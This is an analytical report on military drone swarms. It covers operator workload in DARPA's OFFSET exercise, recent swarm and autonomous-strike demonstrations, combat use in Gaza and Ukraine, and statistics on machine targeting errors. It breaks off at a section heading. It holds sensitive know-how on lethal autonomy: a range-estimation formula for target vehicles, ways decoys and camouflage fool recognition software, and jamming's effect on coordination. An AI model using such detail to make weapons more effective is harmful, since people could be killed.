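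Both commanders said afterwards that choosing individual vehicles was one of the hardest parts of the job. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher's choices. In shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the dispatcher could assign either kind, so the commander sometimes had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered staff nearby. Picking drones by hand took away the advantage of group commands.

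Colleagues also added to the commanders' workload by asking questions and giving new instructions, over the radio or in the room. The commanders had to respond and then turn their attention back to the virtual town.

### How many robots one person commanded

Adams and colleagues write that the swarms at Fort Campbell included up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, but these figures match CCAST's entire fleet. Their appendix lists how many vehicles the team expected to use in each shift. The table combines those expected numbers with the share of estimates that showed overload in the eight recorded shifts at the training site.

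| Shift | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | 93 | 118, later 80 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | 118 planned, 81 after restarts | 30 to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | 31 | None | 0% |
| 18 November, morning | 27 | None | 2.3% |
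| 18 November, afternoon (two commanders) | 140 | 50 | 0% for the one measured |

The total for 14 November is doubtful because the appendix lists 8 ground robots and 78 drones, which add up to 86. The totals also count every available vehicle, whether or not it was moving. On 16 November, the commander deployed 74 of the 91 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes and reached 103 only after the team had added simulated ones. On 17 November, the radio failures kept the planned 118 on the ground.

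No single commander in the appendix deployed 100 real robots in one shift. The only shift with more than 118 available had two commanders, who together deployed 110 vehicles, possibly including simulated ones. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator used Raytheon's system to control 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. No shift in the appendix matches those numbers, although the appendix omits some early shifts, which tended to be smaller. A month before the exercise, Roque (2021) reported in the defence publication Janes that both companies would try to have one operator control more than 200.

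The Northrop Grumman team's robot counts also need careful reading. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the team's description of its system, describes the Fort Campbell exercise as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Williamson and colleagues write that the team had over 200 robots there but normally made about 60 available at a time, and nearly 100 in stress tests.

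Simulated vehicles are a reasonable substitute for some purposes, because the commander gave them the same orders through the same interface. But they never got stuck in traffic or fell from the air. Such problems caused many of the peaks, so 100 real robots would probably have required more attention than a mixture of real and simulated ones.

### Traffic jams at the launch area

DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. Most of the drones were less than 40 centimetres wide, but their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so they needed space around them. Before the exercise, when the team was still planning for 240 vehicles, Brown and Adams calculated that the planned area would hold only 206 at the team's minimum safe distances.

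They also ran 1,600 simulations in which 60 drones inspected 12 buildings. Placing the drones further apart reduced the total time they spent blocked. Launching them in two or three waves often helped too, but four or six waves made congestion worse for one set of buildings. A tighter, honeycomb-like arrangement saved space but caused more blockages. The number of blockages was a misleading measure of congestion, because in the worst jams a few drones stayed stuck for a long time and the count was low.

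After the exercise, Brown and Adams compared the first hour of the guests' day with 20 simulations of the same plan. The timing of blockages was similar, with a correlation of 0.82 between the real and simulated counts per minute. Most real blockages cleared within 30 seconds and very few lasted more than a minute. The simulations gave much the same result without help from a commander, so the drones could probably have cleared most of the blockages themselves.

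This is some support for neglect benevolence outside the laboratory. Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), who designed the headset interface, say in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* that OFFSET commanders had to allow for it early in a mission, when many drones were searching. Later, they more often dealt with robots one by one. However, the comparison with the simulator does not prove that the commander should have waited, because the simulator had no enemy tags and the real commander also launched extra drones that created new traffic.

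### When the links failed

Every CCAST vehicle communicated with the dispatcher over a network similar to a mobile phone network and needed a clear line to its base station. The system could keep working when a building temporarily hid one robot. If the network itself failed, the commander could not direct the swarm, and restarting the network meant restarting the dispatcher and every vehicle. In the shift with two commanders, contact failed about 35 minutes after the first launch, and the team had to restart everything more than once.

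Slow data caused a less obvious problem. One commander recalled issuing orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old, and called it "flying blind". In that time, a drone moving at ten metres per second would have travelled 300 metres from its displayed position, nearly the length of the town. The dispatcher might also have picked the wrong vehicle as a result.

Wind also caused problems on 17 November, when several older drones fell shortly after launch in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. The commander tried to recall all drones of that model, but could not send orders until the display was receiving data again. Walker, Hamell and colleagues found that individual failures could affect the whole mission, mainly by taking up the operator's attention, even though designers often say that a swarm can lose members and carry on.

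The Northrop Grumman team also had radio trouble at the 2020 exercise. Communication faults limited how many robots it could task at once, and its swarm found only about 20% of the tags. By 2021 its robots relayed messages for one another, and Williamson and colleagues report communication problems only in the stress tests. No one jammed the radios in their account or CCAST's, though an enemy would almost certainly try to.

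### How reliable the workload figures are

Both commanders had worked on CCAST since October 2017, helped to develop it and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. They knew, for example, how the route planner was likely to go wrong. Soldiers with a few weeks' training would probably find the same mission harder. One commander was overloaded in 4.8% of estimates and the other in 1.7%, but they worked different shifts, so the gap may partly reflect differences between their missions.

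The commander also had a lot of help from other team members, who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to revive drones. At times, a colleague told the commander which tactics to issue. The exercise therefore tested whether one person could give a swarm its orders while others helped run it. The size of the whole crew matters more than the number of commanders to an army that wants swarms in order to save staff.

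Several measurements were missing. The commander's headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average for visual workload from a model of an earlier task, in which a person supervised one simulated aircraft. They did the same for speech in half the shifts. The noise meter failed at some point in every shift. In the five shifts for which they report good readings, only 22% of the noise data were good, and they filled the gaps with random values based on those readings.

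These problems could bias the results in either direction. A fixed visual score cannot rise when the commander has too much to look at, so the software may have missed some overloads. Stress pushed the estimates up, because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly counted as physical effort. At the start of the guests' day, the software estimated the commander's physical workload at 61, while the commander rated it 18 on a similar scale. The timing of the peaks is more trustworthy than the exact percentage, because many peaks coincided with known problems or bursts of commands.

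The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33, well below the software's estimates, but they were too infrequent to catch short peaks and so cannot show whether those estimates were right. On 17 November, the experimenter missed one set of ratings just before the longest overload began.

Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Leaving out these shifts hardly changes the result, as 2.9% of the remaining estimates showed overload. Adams and colleagues do not score the missions, which is a bigger limitation. They say the commanders completed the missions successfully, but do not report how many tags the swarm found or whether decisions got worse during overloads. They also did not run comparison missions with another interface, more commanders or software alone.

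Even so, the exercise is good evidence that a well-trained person can direct dozens of real robots for hours, or more than 100 if some are simulated, as long as software can choose the vehicles and routes. That is far more than the fan-out formula gives for robots that each need their own instructions. The exercise also suggests that reliable automation and radio links matter more than a higher limit on the number of robots per person.

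### Why tags are not targets

The exercise provides much less evidence about whether a commander could judge what to attack. The tags that stood for enemies were unambiguous, so once a camera had read one correctly, there was nothing left to interpret. The commander saw an icon on the map instead of a blurred image of a person who might be carrying a rifle or a shovel. No tag represented a civilian whom the software was likely to mistake for a fighter, so the commander had no such errors to catch.

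DARPA used tags so that the teams could concentrate on building larger swarms. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition would produce false identifications and could increase the commander's workload. Live video would not necessarily solve the problem. CCAST tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and drones often lost contact. Inside buildings, the drones had no link.

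The number of finds would also be a problem for a single reviewer. In one run at Fort Campbell, the Northrop Grumman swarm found more than 600 tags in 20 minutes. Many were only signposts or clues, but if one in five had been a possible target, one person spending ten seconds on each would have needed more than 20 minutes to review them.

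## Demonstrations and combat use

In the OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell, the robots searched for printed tags, and nobody jammed their radios. Later demonstrations have used live warheads, and armed forces have used groups of drones in combat, but the accounts of these cases are much less detailed. The OFFSET researchers published workload readings from 12 shifts and described what went wrong. Most of the evidence since then comes from press releases, short news reports or one side in a war.

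To compare the cases, readers need to know how many drones flew, who chose the targets, who permitted force, whether anyone jammed or opposed the drones, and what the organisers measured. Few accounts cover all of this.

### Perdix

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, a test range in California. Each drone had a wingspan of 30 centimetres, weighed 290 grams and could fly for about 20 minutes. The US Department of Defense said the drones had made decisions collectively, adapted their formation and shown "self-healing". William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, said the swarm had no leader and could adjust when drones joined or left. Perdix was a swarm rather than a large salvo because every drone communicated with every other.

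The test was largely about hardware. The fighters ejected the drones from their flare dispensers at Mach 0.6, about 700 kilometres per hour, in air at −10°C. The department said this confirmed the reliability of a design made entirely from commercial parts. But its announcement does not include the number of drones that failed or any measure of how well the others kept formation.

Perdix was a surveillance drone, so nobody had to choose a target or authorize force. Roper stressed that humans would always be in the loop in the Defense Department's future battle network. The announcement does not mention jamming, which would have been a hard test for a design in which all 103 drones exchange messages.

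### The Orchestrator challenge

The Perdix drones were identical, but armed forces now buy drones from many makers. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each drone still needed at least one trained operator directing it constantly for all but the most basic tasks.

The same month, the Pentagon opened a competition for software to change this. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers up to $100 million for a system that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for drones of any make. Companies work through increasingly difficult "sprints", and any company that fails one leaves the competition. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice controlled AI drones*, citing Bloomberg, names SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI among the competitors.

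Lieutenant General Frank Donovan directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the challenge's sponsors. He wants commanders to describe the effect they want, its limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without clicking through menus. He also wants the human, whom he calls "the ethical decision maker", to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. These requirements do not specify whether a person would approve each strike, each attack or a whole mission.

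CCAST's dispatcher at Fort Campbell could already choose vehicles once the commander had picked a tactic and a place. The Orchestrator must also work out the tactic from ordinary language, for vehicles from different companies. If it misinterprets an order, it could send many drones to the wrong place at once, so the operator needs to see its interpretation before the drones act.

The Pentagon has not yet released any results. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a 19 November announcement that the programme had advanced and that results would follow when the challenge ends. In the announcement, a Navy SEAL says the work will reduce operators' workload, but the announcement gives no workload measurements or number of drones.

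The competition could produce better evidence than most demonstrations, because several companies' software may face the same tasks. The Pentagon would first have to publish all the scores, including those of companies that dropped out, and have a conventional crew fly the same missions. The results would clearly be useful to the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to fuse US military drone operations.

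### Three drones with live warheads

At Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets with armour-piercing warheads. Auterion (2026), which supplied the software, announced the test in January and called it the first time a company had shown a "one-to-many lethal strike" with small, expendable drones in live fire.

According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and the final approach. The work was divided similarly in Auterion's demonstration with five quadcopters and a tank, but the drones in Florida had to reach three targets, so the software had to keep the three attacks from interfering with one another.

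The test is good evidence that one person can launch three coordinated strikes without steering each drone. It is much weaker evidence for Auterion's claim that a single soldier can now deliver combat power that once required "entire formations". A formation can search for an enemy, survive an attack and continue after losses, and three hits on a range do not show that a soldier with three drones could do the same.

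### The Swedish drone that chose its target

In January 2026, software also chose the target in a test at a Swedish range. A small drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Amir's report of the test, gives further details.

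The radio link worked throughout the test, so the human was on the loop even though the software chose the target. Because the drone did its computing on board, it should be able to finish such an attack without a link. The test did not include a link failure, which would have left the people watching unable to stop the drone.

The software company involved appears to describe the same trials in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). Its program looks for three kinds of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It then estimates how far away each one is from its apparent size:

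distance = focal length × real width / width in the image

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres wide that spans 30 pixels in the image is 100 metres away. If the software draws the vehicle's outline one pixel too narrow, the estimate rises to about 103 metres. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5% to 5% for single images. It reduced these errors by averaging the estimates from several images, giving more weight to those in which the software was more confident. The final estimates came within one to two metres of the target's true position.

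This method depends on recognising the vehicle correctly. If the vehicle in the example were a 2-metre-wide car that the software had mistaken for a launcher, it would be only 67 metres away. Averaging more images would not correct this, because the software would use the wrong width every time.

The program scores each object and passes the highest-scoring one to the steering software. People can configure the criteria before the mission, so they influence the choice without seeing the candidates. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. Processing an image takes about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves about 60 centimetres.

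Scaleout's account differs from the press reports. It names a different drone, describes no weapon release, and does not list an engineering vehicle among the targets. The vehicle may have stood in for a launcher, or the accounts may describe different flights. The strike was a success if the vehicle represented a launcher, but an error if it was there as a distraction. InternetUA reports that a BAE Systems drone made the strike, but the company's own release about the three-day event does not mention it.

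Weapons could find their own targets before the Swedish test. InternetUA points out that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can detect and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. The Harpy recognises a radar by its signal, however, whereas a drone that relies on a camera has to distinguish one vehicle from another. Only one drone took part in the Swedish test, so it did not demonstrate a swarm. Scaleout has designed its software to share detections between drones, but calls coordination among several of them the next step.

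### A defensive swarm against other drones

Lockheed Martin (2026) flew its swarm against a group of "hostile" drones at the US Army's T-REX technology exercise. The company's radar detected the attackers, and software launched defenders from a truck and arranged them in a three-dimensional barrier. When the attackers split up or changed speed, the software recalculated the defenders' positions. One operator managed the whole swarm.

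Software is well suited to controlling a barrier of this kind. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers three kilometres in a minute, and a person would struggle to reposition each defender by hand in that time. The calculation is a form of task allocation, made harder because the sites keep moving.

The operator kept general control over the use of force, because the defenders could lock on to individual attackers and intercept them only after the operator had switched on a terminal-guidance mode. According to Lockheed Martin, that one action covered an engagement with several attackers, so the operator did not have to approve each interception. Such a broad authorisation is easier to justify when the targets are uncrewed aircraft than when they are vehicles that might contain civilians.

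Two of the defending drones temporarily lost their connection, and Lockheed Martin reports that the barrier "remained effective". The company does not define "effective" or give the number of drones on either side. It claims that the drones locked on, "establishing the ability" to intercept, but does not report that any defender hit an attacker. The exercise therefore shows that the software could form and adjust a barrier, but not how many attackers would get through.

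### Different drones working together

In a flight over Oklahoma, Shield AI's Hivemind software coordinated a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, with Hornet drones from the European company Destinus. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) reports that the V-BAT relayed messages between a ground station and "multiple" Hornets. Operators loaded plans before launch and sent changes during the flight, and the software had to adjust the routes of several aircraft.

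The relay addresses one of the problems that CCAST had at Fort Campbell, where a vehicle needed a clear line to its base station. An aircraft high above the others can reach drones that a hill or building hides from the ground. But if the enemy shoots it down, the Hornets may lose contact with the operator. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* suggests that the relay would keep the link open under jamming, but neither account describes any jamming in the test.

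A later test in Segovia, Spain, moved from coordination to attack. According to Shield AI (2026), the test included mission planning, flying close to the terrain, changing targets in flight and a final manoeuvre that the drone carried out by itself "on operator command". The operator thus still decided whether to attack, while software flew the drone.

The companies claim more than they have shown. A Shield AI vice president called the result "repeatable" and "fieldable", yet the same release lists repeatability and reliability among the things the next phase will evaluate. That phase is planned for Ukraine with Destinus's Ruta, a jet-powered strike drone, and should be more informative than another flight over a quiet range.

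### Army trials in the United States and Europe

The US Army held Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg in August 2026 to find out how robots could help troops break through obstacles such as minefields. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a trial that combined drone swarms with autonomous trucks, obstacle-clearing robots, mine detectors and defences against drones. Soldiers rather than company staff flew some of the drones, and a person had to authorise fire from the anti-drone turret. Oliverio does not report how large the swarms were or who chose their targets, so the trial adds little to the comparison between software and people.

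Its value lies in testing the swarm alongside other equipment and with soldiers operating it. A swarm that works well alone may interfere with trucks, artillery or other drones, and soldiers may use it differently from the engineers who built it. The Army collected feedback from soldiers and companies, which could reveal such problems even without a formal score.

Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*, reports a live-fire demonstration in Germany that also combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. The Army is using such events to decide what its future units should look like, which is a different aim from measuring how often the drones make the right decision.

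European forces have their own programmes. German trials linked reconnaissance drones with loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* reports that the German armed forces want a usable system by 2027. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes as a system for a single operator. Sweden and the manufacturer Saab have developed software for up to 100 drones, according to SOFX's *Sweden to Test Advanced Drone Swarm Technology in March* (2025). That figure is a design capacity, not the number of drones flown.

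### Chinese claims

The largest claim about a single operator comes from Chinese state television, which reported in January 2026 that one soldier could direct more than 200 drones. That is about twice the size of the Perdix swarm and larger than any real fleet that one commander controlled in the OFFSET records.

Earlier demonstrations make it plausible that China can launch a swarm of 200 drones. The state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and a 2020 video shows a truck with 48 launch tubes. Launching 200 drones would take five such trucks.

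The claim about control is harder to assess, because video can confirm that many drones took off but may not show whether they are dividing tasks among themselves or flying pre-programmed routes. Even if 200 drones do respond to one soldier, they might be doing something simple. A single command can send them all to one area, but one person would need more than half an hour to judge 200 possible targets at ten seconds each.

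Until someone publishes more details, the safest reading is that China has shown it can launch large groups of drones and says that one soldier can direct them. To check the second claim, outsiders would need to know what the soldier decided, how many people helped, and what happened when drones failed or lost contact. A broadcast that the Chinese armed forces help to produce is poor evidence on those points, as is a Western manufacturer's press release.

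### The demonstrations compared

| Demonstration | Drones | Who chose the targets | Who permitted force | Jamming or opponent | Published result | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | No targets | No weapons | None reported | Drones survived ejection and flew as a group | Pentagon |
| Florida, January 2026 | 3 | Operator | Operator | Test range | Three targets destroyed | Manufacturer |
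| Sweden, January 2026 | 1 | Software | People, before launch | Link stayed open | One vehicle hit | Press |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | "Multiple" | No strike | No strike | None reported | Routes changed in flight | Manufacturer, press |
| Spain, 2026 | Not given | Not given | Operator | None reported | Full mission sequence completed | Manufacturer |
| T-REX, 2026 | Not given | Radar and software | Operator, for the engagement | Opposing drones | Barrier held after two lost contact | Manufacturer |
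| Fort Bragg, August 2026 | Not given | Not given | A person, for the anti-drone turret | Not given | None | Army, press |
| Chinese broadcast, January 2026 | Over 200 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None | State media |

In these tests, drones in larger groups had less to do. The Perdix drones flew in formation without weapons, while the strikes in Florida and Sweden involved three drones and one drone respectively. None of the tests combined a hundred drones, uncertain targets, live weapons and an enemy trying to disrupt the drones.

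### How much one success can prove

A successful demonstration puts only a loose limit on how often a system fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A common standard is to reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely.

By that standard, the single Swedish strike is compatible with any success rate above 5%. The three hits in Florida are compatible with any rate above 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. To show that a drone succeeds at least 95% of the time, a company would need 59 successes in a row.

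Even these limits are too favorable to the manufacturers. Three drones running the same software on the same day are not independent, because one fault or gust of wind could affect them all. Companies also choose what to announce. If a system works only half the time and its maker tries five times, the maker has a 97% chance of at least one success to announce.

More flights alone would not show whether software does better than people. The Florida test would also have needed a comparison group, such as three pilots who each attacked one of the three targets under the same conditions. The pilots might also have hit all three, in which case the software's advantage would be that it needed fewer people, not that it was more accurate.

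### Israel in Gaza, 2021

Combat use avoids some of these problems because the enemy does not cooperate. The earliest widely reported case was in Gaza in May 2021, when Israeli forces fighting there used a group of small drones to find and attack militants. New Scientist described it the following month as the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Israeli media later reported more than 30 missions, many against rocket-launching sites.

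No one has published the results of the thirty missions, which would otherwise be a much better record than a single demonstration. The reports did not establish how many drones flew on each mission, how much they coordinated among themselves, how often they identified the wrong target, or which decisions people made. The word "swarm" could therefore describe anything from drones that divided up a search by themselves to several drones whose pictures appeared on one soldier's screen.

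Hamas also had far less equipment for jamming drones in Gaza than Russia has in Ukraine, so success in Gaza does not show that the same system would keep working against a better-equipped army.

### Ukraine's small groups

The best-described case of coordinated drones in combat comes from Ukraine. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical group had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two with small bombs. The largest groups in combat had eight drones, and the company had tested the software with up to 25.

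The soldiers chose the target, and the drones worked out when to attack and in what order. If one drone ran short of power, another could take its place. The drones meet the usual definition of a swarm because they communicated and changed their plan together. This case also fits Fink and Westlake's account of Ukrainian practice.

The unit needed three people for such a mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. An officer estimated that the same attack would otherwise take nine. The smaller crew still had one person for every drone, a much higher ratio than one commander for 100 robots. This suggests that much of the work in combat lies outside flying and task allocation.

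The officer's estimate is also the closest comparison available with human control, though nobody appears to have run the two kinds of mission side by side. A record of 100 missions would be enough for a useful comparison. If ten had failed, the true failure rate would probably lie between 5% and 18%. An army could compare that with a similar number of attacks by separately piloted drones on the same part of the front. It would need to count both misses and attacks on the wrong target, because software that attacks more quickly might reduce one and increase the other.

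Ukraine is also testing software that chooses targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, cites former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that the tests are taking place in Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from attacks in these tests when Meduza published its summary in August.

### The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts concluded that it had chosen its final target without an operator. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments.

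The investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drone. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer that its makers had not encrypted. On it, experts found terrain images that would help the drone stay on course and code indicating what kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Such computers cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but they are available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

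The missing antennas are strong evidence that no one controlled the drone near the end of its flight. But they are also consistent with a drone that flew to fixed coordinates, so the case for autonomous targeting rests on the camera and the code. Both pieces of evidence come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. New York Times reporters examined two similar wrecks, but the newspaper did not show the drone that killed the three people. This is the best-documented case from 2026, but no neutral investigator has confirmed it.

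If the account is right, an operator would program the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the software would then pick a target there, such as propane tanks. The operator, rather than the software, may therefore have made the decision that put civilians in danger. The drone may have hit a wall because it flew badly, not because it misidentified something. The attack shows that Russia was prepared to let software finish an attack without supervision, but it is a poor test of whether the software judges targets worse than a person would.

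The six drones were probably not a swarm either. They sent no radio signals, so they could not have used radio to share targets or reassign them after a loss. They could have coordinated by watching one another through their cameras, but the investigators did not report that they did. They are better described as six autonomous weapons flying to the same place. Without coordination, several such drones could all select the same tank and leave the others untouched.

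Several reports treat the Zaporizhzhia attack as the first in which a fully autonomous drone killed people, but an earlier case in Libya makes that uncertain. United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that forces there had targeted retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link. The experts did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating by itself.

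### Mass launches

Ukraine also launches drones in salvos, as Russia does with its Shaheds. Defence Blog reports that Ukraine sent more than 400 drones into Russia on the night before 6 June 2026, hitting a naval base and a refinery.

Counting such attacks as swarms would make combat use look far more advanced than the demonstrations. The attacks show that both countries can build, program and launch drones in the hundreds. They provide almost no evidence of how well software makes decisions during a mission, because people made most of the decisions before launch.

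An attacker can also achieve a lot with a mass launch of drones that do not coordinate as a swarm. A refinery does not move, so planners can assign several drones to each part of it in advance and expect some to get through. Coordination would save drones by redirecting those whose targets were already burning. But if the drones are cheap, the attacker may prefer to launch more of them rather than add radios that an enemy can jam or detect.

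### Why groups in combat are smaller

Perdix had 103 drones and the Chinese claim is for 200, while the Ukrainian groups usually had three and at most eight. Much of this gap reflects the difference between drones flying together and drones attacking together. The demonstrations in which drones attacked something used between one and five drones, about as many as in combat.

Jamming is the most common explanation. TechRadar names interference, limited bandwidth and the need for powerful onboard computers as obstacles to coordinating dozens or hundreds of drones. In Ukraine, the drones over Zaporizhzhia avoided jamming by not using radio, but this also removed the usual way of coordinating them. Better equipment may help. MilitaryLeak reports that V-BATs in Ukraine have withstood electronic attacks that brought down other drones, though those are individual aircraft and not a swarm.

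A lack of computing power seems a less convincing explanation, at least for recognising targets. The Swedish and Russian drones both used small Nvidia computers from the Jetson Orin family, and the Russian attack shows that an army can afford to lose them. Sharing information among 100 drones is a separate problem because it requires radio bandwidth, which a faster computer does not increase.

A shortage of drones may hold back the United States. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group grew out of Replicator, an initiative to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed a key August goal, according to Defense One (2026). But Russia and Ukraine launch hundreds of drones in a night, so a shortage cannot explain why they use small groups.

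Many targets need only a few drones. Two may be enough to bomb a vehicle or a trench, and a third can watch the result. Sending 50 would waste most of them unless the swarm could find 50 targets, which the operator would then have to approve. Large swarms are also difficult to launch. CCAST had staff to lay out its drones, replace batteries and restart the system, but a crew doing this work near the front would be an easy target for enemy drones.

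The gap could also look larger than it is, because armies have good reasons to hide a new method of attack, while companies benefit from publicising their largest flights. A swarm of 30 drones might already have flown in combat without any public report. Still, large swarms would be hard to conceal for long in a war where both sides film constantly and examine each other's wreckage.

The most likely explanation is a combination of unreliable links and limited need. If so, large swarms should appear first where an attacker faces little jamming and has many targets close together, such as a column of vehicles or an airfield. They may also appear early in defence against mass launches, because the defender has to stop many drones within minutes and can operate close to its own radios. The planned tests of Shield AI's software in Ukraine could provide early evidence if the companies report how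 many drones flew under jamming and how many failed.

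## Machine targeting errors and whether human approval catches them

Software usually judges what an object is before a drone attacks it, and in many of the systems described so far, a person then decides whether to strike. Human approval protects against the software's mistakes only if the person notices them. Armed forces rarely publish how often the software or the person is wrong, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people received bad advice and from investigations of air-defence crews who shot down the wrong aircraft.

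### How software recognises a target

Developers usually train recognition software on thousands of images in which people have outlined and labeled each vehicle. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to those labels. In flight, the software draws a box around each object it detects and gives it a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.87". The drone reports only objects that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces false alarms, but the drone then misses more real launchers.

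The program relies on whatever features separated launchers from other vehicles in its training images. Fog and snow blur those features, and a camouflage net breaks up the vehicle's outline. Decoy builders copy the same features, so a good decoy in the open can score higher than a real launcher under a net. The program's confidence score does little to prevent these errors, because a program can be highly confident about an object unlike anything in its training.

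Most of a program's nominations can also be wrong when civilian vehicles far outnumber launchers. Suppose a program recognises 90% of launchers and mislabels 1% of other vehicles as launchers. On a test range with 100 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it nominates 90 launchers and 9 other vehicles, so 91% of its nominations are right. In a province with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the same error rates lead it to nominate 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only 8% are right. The 1% could also rise if the province has vehicles that were missing from the training images, such as a local type of tanker lorry.

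### Published error rates

The most specific public figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in drone video and other data. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, as Livingstone reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, so current software may do much better. Each percentage also combines two different errors, missing a real target and labelling a harmless vehicle as a target.

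In the same article, Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is mainly an estimate of missed targets, and a program could miss many of those without ever attacking a civilian vehicle.

No comparable error rates from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public for any drone swarm, including those in the recent demonstrations.

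A machine can correctly recognise an object that is not a legitimate target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

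Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. But the number of US strikes that used Maven is still secret, so other changes in the campaign could explain the increase.

### The same mistake a hundred times

A common-mode failure is one fault that affects every drone at once because all run the same software. If 100 pilots each have a 5% chance of misidentifying a vehicle, and their errors are independent, they will make five mistakes on average and more than ten in only about one mission in a hundred. A hundred drones running the same program with the same error rate will also average five mistakes. But if the program misreads a type of decoy the enemy has deployed, all the drones that encounter it can be wrong together. In the extreme case, the drones make no mistakes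 in 95 missions out of 100 and a hundred mistakes in each of the other five.

Statisticians measure this spread with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r])

Here n is the number of drones, p is each drone's chance of error, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two drones. With 100 drones and a 5% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 2 if the errors are independent (r = 0). It rises to 10 if r is 0.2, and to 22 if the drones always err together (r = 1). Even a modest correlation makes missions with many errors much more likely.

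Shared errors also make agreement among drones less reassuring. If five observers each err independently 5% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Five copies of one program with the same error rate, processing the same picture, will all make the same mistakes, so their majority will still be wrong 5% of the time.

Pilots who attended the same briefing can share a false belief and make the same mistake, while drones running the same software may classify a vehicle differently if they view it from different angles. An army could reduce shared mistakes by loading different programs on different drones, but programs trained on the same images may still fail in the same way. Shared software is easier to correct, because one update can fix every drone, whereas an air force would have to retrain each pilot. A human reviewer may also notice a repeated mistake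 more easily. The reviewer could miss one bus labelled as a launcher, but would probably become suspicious after seeing thirty in a row.

### Experiments on following machine advice

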